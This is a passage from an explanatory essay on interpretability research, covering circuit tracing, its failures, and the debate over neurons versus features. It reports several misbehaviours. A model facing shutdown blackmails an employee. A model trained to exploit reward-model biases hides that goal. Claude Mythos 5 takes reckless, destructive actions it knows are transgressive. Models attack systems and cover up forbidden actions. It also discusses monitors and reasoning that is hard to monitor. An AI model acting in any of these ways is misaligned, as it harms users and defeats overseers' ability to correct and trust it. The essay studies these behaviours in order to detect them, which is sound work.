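The team also found a natural hallucination that fits this explanation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the team strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, whose name it didn't recognise, it declined without any intervention. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to turn off the model's default of declining, even though it couldn't name one of his papers. With that default off, a well-known deep learning paper was a reasonable guess.

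In *Interpretability*, the speakers suggest two remedies. One is to make the model better at judging whether it knows something. Strad, who summarised the video on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that larger models already hallucinate less partly for this reason. The other is to improve communication between the part of the model that produces answers and the part that judges whether it has one. The Karpathy case shows why both might help, because the model based its judgement on the name when it should have based it on whether it could recall a paper. Both remedies have drawbacks. A more cautious model may decline easy questions it would have answered correctly, and checking uses computation and capacity that the model could have used for the answer.

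### Plan A and plan B

The speakers' argument about safety starts from the same kind of failure. People may come to trust a model because its "plan A" works as intended on common tasks. When plan A fails, the model may switch to a "plan B" made up of other, unexpected strategies that it picked up in training. The cosine problem is a small example. Someone who tested Haiku only on square roots would conclude that it does the calculations it describes, and would not find out what it does when a calculation is too hard.

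Whether a model's account of its reasoning can be trusted matters more as people delegate more work to it. The speakers mention a model that writes thousands of lines of code that its users only skim. Strad's summary also describes an experiment by another Anthropic team, in which a model in a fictional company faced being shut down and tried to blackmail an employee to prevent it. The model's ordinary office work would have given little warning of this behavior.

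The argument is a good reason to distrust a clean record on easy tasks, but a weaker reason to expect circuit tracing to solve the problem. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so a graph of the square root problem wouldn't show the backwards reasoning either. Unless some sign of plan B is always present, researchers would have to find a prompt that triggers it.

### A model with a hidden goal

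Such a trace was present in a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. They first gave the model texts about a fictional Oxford study that listed the biases, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit listed biases that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal. Asking the model about this goal did not reveal it, because the model had learned not to disclose it.

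Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for this model and found one feature that responded to texts about the fictional study. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements on various subjects, laid out as dialogues, and the feature was active in all of them. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris that touches on one of the biases. This suggests that the goal had become part of the Assistant character.

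The researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones to see whether they affected what the model wrote. The probability that it would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In another test, the model listed top law schools and then abruptly changed the subject. In 42% of samples it told the user to report crimes by calling 9-1-1, and in 56% it told the user to vote. With the features suppressed, these rates fell to 6% and 0%.

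In a third example, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, because one of the biases favoured chocolate in recipes. Recipe features unrelated to the bias features contributed most to this answer, but suppressing the bias features still changed it to "vegetables". Training seems to have created a simple habit here as well as a goal.

These results are impressive, but the team knew what the goal was and which texts described it, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety. They write that finding no problem would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

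### Interpretability in safety assessments

Anthropic has nevertheless started to use interpretability when it assesses new models, and it reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried attribution graphs as a practical tool for investigating the model's behaviour. It also tried sparse autoencoders, the earlier kind of feature dictionary that produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

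The next major assessment relied heavily on simpler tools. It covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model to date. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To pick out the features that mattered, the team used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. This method can show that a model represents its action as deceptive, but it doesn't trace the steps that led there, which an attribution graph tries to do.

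In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. The actions alone couldn't establish this, because a model without that awareness might do the same things. The model's own explanation would be poor evidence either way. Teaching a model that an action is wrong won't help much if it already represents the action as wrong.

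Cost is another reason to prefer simple tools once a model is in use. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that monitoring has to be cheap, because a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs. Probes are cheap enough, and they can check for a specific thought, such as one related to sabotage or deception. Nanda also sees a use for interpretability after a monitor raises an alarm, when researchers need to understand what went wrong and how worried to be.

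## What could the researchers not explain, and has that changed?

The speakers in the video are open about how often their method fails, but their figures are easy to confuse. One of them reportedly said that the "microscope", meaning circuit tracing, works about 20% of the time. That is how often someone who applies it to a prompt learns how the model reached its answer. Another remark, "currently we've only 20% succeeded at that scientific project", is about the search for the right concepts to describe language models, and gives an impression of progress that nobody could measure. In the biology paper, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is roughly the same kind of success rate as the 20% for the microscope.

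The researchers picked the prompts and chose the published cases from their successes, so they call those cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure therefore does not mean that they can explain a quarter of what Claude does.

### Why the model looks where it looks

Many of the failures occur because the method freezes the model's attention patterns, so its graphs can't show why the model took information from one place and not another. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this makes their graphs "essentially useless".

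One of their examples is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Researchers already knew that small models do this with an attention head that finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph contains only edges from "Sally" to "say Sally", so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see this as a step backwards from older methods.

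A multiple-choice question caused a similar problem. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the model correctly chose option B. The graph linked this choice to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" that marks a correct answer, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. On further investigation, the team found three such features and showed with interventions that they were crucial, but much of the team's explanation of how they work is conjecture.

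In two of the best-known examples, the method misses an important step. In the French version of the "opposite of small" prompt, the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend. The method does not show this step, which is central to the circuit, and Lindsey and colleagues offer the example as a kind of counterexample to their own approach. In the cosine problem, the method does not show what draws the model's attention to the user's hint, which anyone trying to stop this behaviour would need to know. The researchers guess that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved.

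Attention is harder to trace because it depends on two positions at once. Up to scaling, the score that determines how much a head at position $i$ attends to position $j$ is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If each vector is roughly a sum of features, with activations $a$ and directions $d$, the score splits into pairs:

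$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{s} \sum_{t} a_s\, a_t \left(d_s^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_t\right)$$

Here $s$ runs over the features at position $i$ and $t$ over those at position $j$. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention. The drawback is that with 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs to consider, and the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads.

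Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach in March 2025 and described attention as one of the most important directions for future work. In July 2025, shortly before the video came out, Anthropic published a method that attributes attention to pairs of features in this way. Researchers can now investigate why an attention head attended to a particular word, though adding this information makes an already complicated graph larger.

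### What the features miss

The transcoder has no feature for some of the concepts a model uses, and it reconstructs unusual text badly. Whatever it misses goes into error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace back. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", features supplied about 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered. But only 61% of the prompt's influence on the output passed entirely through features, because one error node anywhere on a path breaks the explanation.

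The worst example is a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts, so this is a serious weakness for safety work.

More features would reduce the errors, with diminishing returns, but they would also worsen the problem of features being too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A general feature can also stop covering cases that have their own specific features, leaving something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The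 team compensates by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the answer is a dictionary of features with several levels of generality, and suggest "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders as a possible start.

The graphs leave out inactive features by default, but these can matter too. When Haiku invents an answer about a familiar name, part of the explanation is that its "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found those features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown Michael Batkin and keeping features that were active in either. This works well for someone who already suspects what is missing, but anyone else has tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

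Labels are a further source of error. Addition is the one domain where the team could check a label against every possible input, and it found numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. For instance, it had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5, because the example texts fit both labels. Ameisen and colleagues expect mislabeling to be much worse for subjects such as refusals, where dozens of features may differ only slightly and labels can't be checked against every possible input.

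### Does the copy work like the original?

The 50% match with the original model's next token comes from the 18-layer test model, not Haiku, using its largest transcoder, which has 10 million features. The researchers used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so including easy tokens would probably have raised the score.

Working by the same mechanisms as the original model, which the paper calls mechanistic faithfulness, is a stricter standard than matching its output. A copy could reproduce the original perfectly on familiar text and still respond differently to something new. The cross-layer transcoder may fall short of this standard where it collapses the chain of Copenhagen features. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other, but the shorter graph doesn't show this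 loop.

To measure faithfulness, the team took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and recorded the effect on later features in the original model. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. That is a good result, although, as with the Dallas interventions, the technique itself accounts for some of the agreement.

In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size could become very inaccurate. The largest transcoders did slightly worse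 than smaller ones, so training bigger ones is unlikely to solve this.

The interventions on Dallas and Texas still worked well because they tested coarser claims. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the layer where the change has the greatest effect, and check whether the output moves in the expected direction. More precise predictions sometimes fail. For 36+59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have made it answer 92, as if both numbers ended in 6, but it answered 91.

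### Reading neurons instead

Researchers could avoid an unfaithful copy by tracing the model's own neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues mentioned this option and expected someone to develop better methods than cross-layer transcoders. But when they compared transcoders with neurons, ignoring weak activations, the transcoders did substantially better on every measure. Both papers also took it as established that single neurons mix unrelated concepts.

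The evidence has since shifted towards neurons. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through the neurons of a Llama model and reported in January 2026 that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. They used a different model and a different way of tracing influence, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier comparison, but it does show that researchers can find a readable circuit without spending a lot of compute on training a dictionary of features.

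In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reason for building dictionaries. Cammarata helped establish the older view and now thinks the field misread the evidence for it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the concept there for later neurons to recover. According to the essay, no later neuron recovers it, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

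A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. Many of the apparently mixed neurons seem to have taken on new jobs during training by extending old ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

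Whether that neuron has one function or three is a matter of judgement. Cammarata says the percentage depends on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer a more testable version of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the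 fact.

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that readable neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. For detecting harmful text, the neurons work better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Critics have focused on whether the results extend to other models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed for the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family,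 the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

This objection is fair, because the effort of reading a circuit depends on the number of neurons, not the percentage. But it isn't decisive, because preserving all of a model's predictions takes more neurons than explaining one answer. Arora and colleagues needed only 23 neurons for the main steps of the Dallas question.

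In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The response adds that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that no one has seen yet. Descriptions that fit a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold on the prompts where such behaviour appears. The scrambled malware request exposed this weakness in transcoders, and descriptions of neurons have not yet passed a similar test.

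### Labour, scale and theory

The speakers in the video also stress how much expert work the analysis takes. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Pruning typically leaves about one in 500 edges, but that can still be tens of thousands. The team found its own labels more reliable than those from its automated system.

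AI systems have since taken over some of this work. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would activate. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons for some of their experiments. This progress suggests that the limit of a few hours per prompt may be temporary. Experts are still needed, though, because describing a part is easier to automate than explaining how hundreds of parts produce an answer.

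The speakers also acknowledge that they worked on smaller models. Outside researchers face a tighter limit because they have to train their own transcoders or use ones that others have released. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The team released its graph viewer publicly, and the free circuit-tracing library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues described has made experiments on small open models fairly routine. Tracing neurons requires no transcoder training, which may matter as much to outside researchers as the argument about superposition.

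Researchers have made less progress on how circuits form during training. Cammarata's examples of neurons that grow new branches are a start, but they describe what happened and don't predict what will happen. Even for one model, the team has had little success in getting from single prompts to general rules. In principle, a transcoder's weights could provide such rules because they connect its features in the same way on every prompt, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so have no effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers got a readable general map for addition by keeping only features that are active on sums, but they found most other connections hard to understand.

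In the August 2026 talk *Interpretability*, Batson said that the field still lacks a strong theory. He called present analysis "artisanal" and proposed open problems that mathematicians could study in simplified models. The speakers in the video made a closely related complaint, that they lack the right vocabulary. Whether the basic unit is a feature or a neuron was still in dispute in November 2026, and it is hard to build a theory before settling that.

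### Is full understanding still the goal?

Some researchers doubt that ambitious reverse-engineering should be the goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this approach. The team would instead choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with empirical feedback. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says one of the examples that influenced this view was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

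The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and argue that its discoveries are the best measure of its value. On this view, finding a planned rhyme is a success even if nobody can use it, because descriptive work came before many advances in biology. The pragmatic reply is that an interesting explanation can be wrong or useless without anyone noticing, whereas researchers can detect the failure by using a task with a measurable result. The mistakes in the addition labels support this reply, because the team found them only by being able to check every sum.

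Anthropic's team has now moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, says the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

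These reasons are about urgency and don't show that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata thinks the outlook for full understanding is far better than many researchers feared, because they can study the network directly without untangling it first. If that is right, the largest laboratory in this ambitious programme may have given it lower priority just as it was becoming easier.
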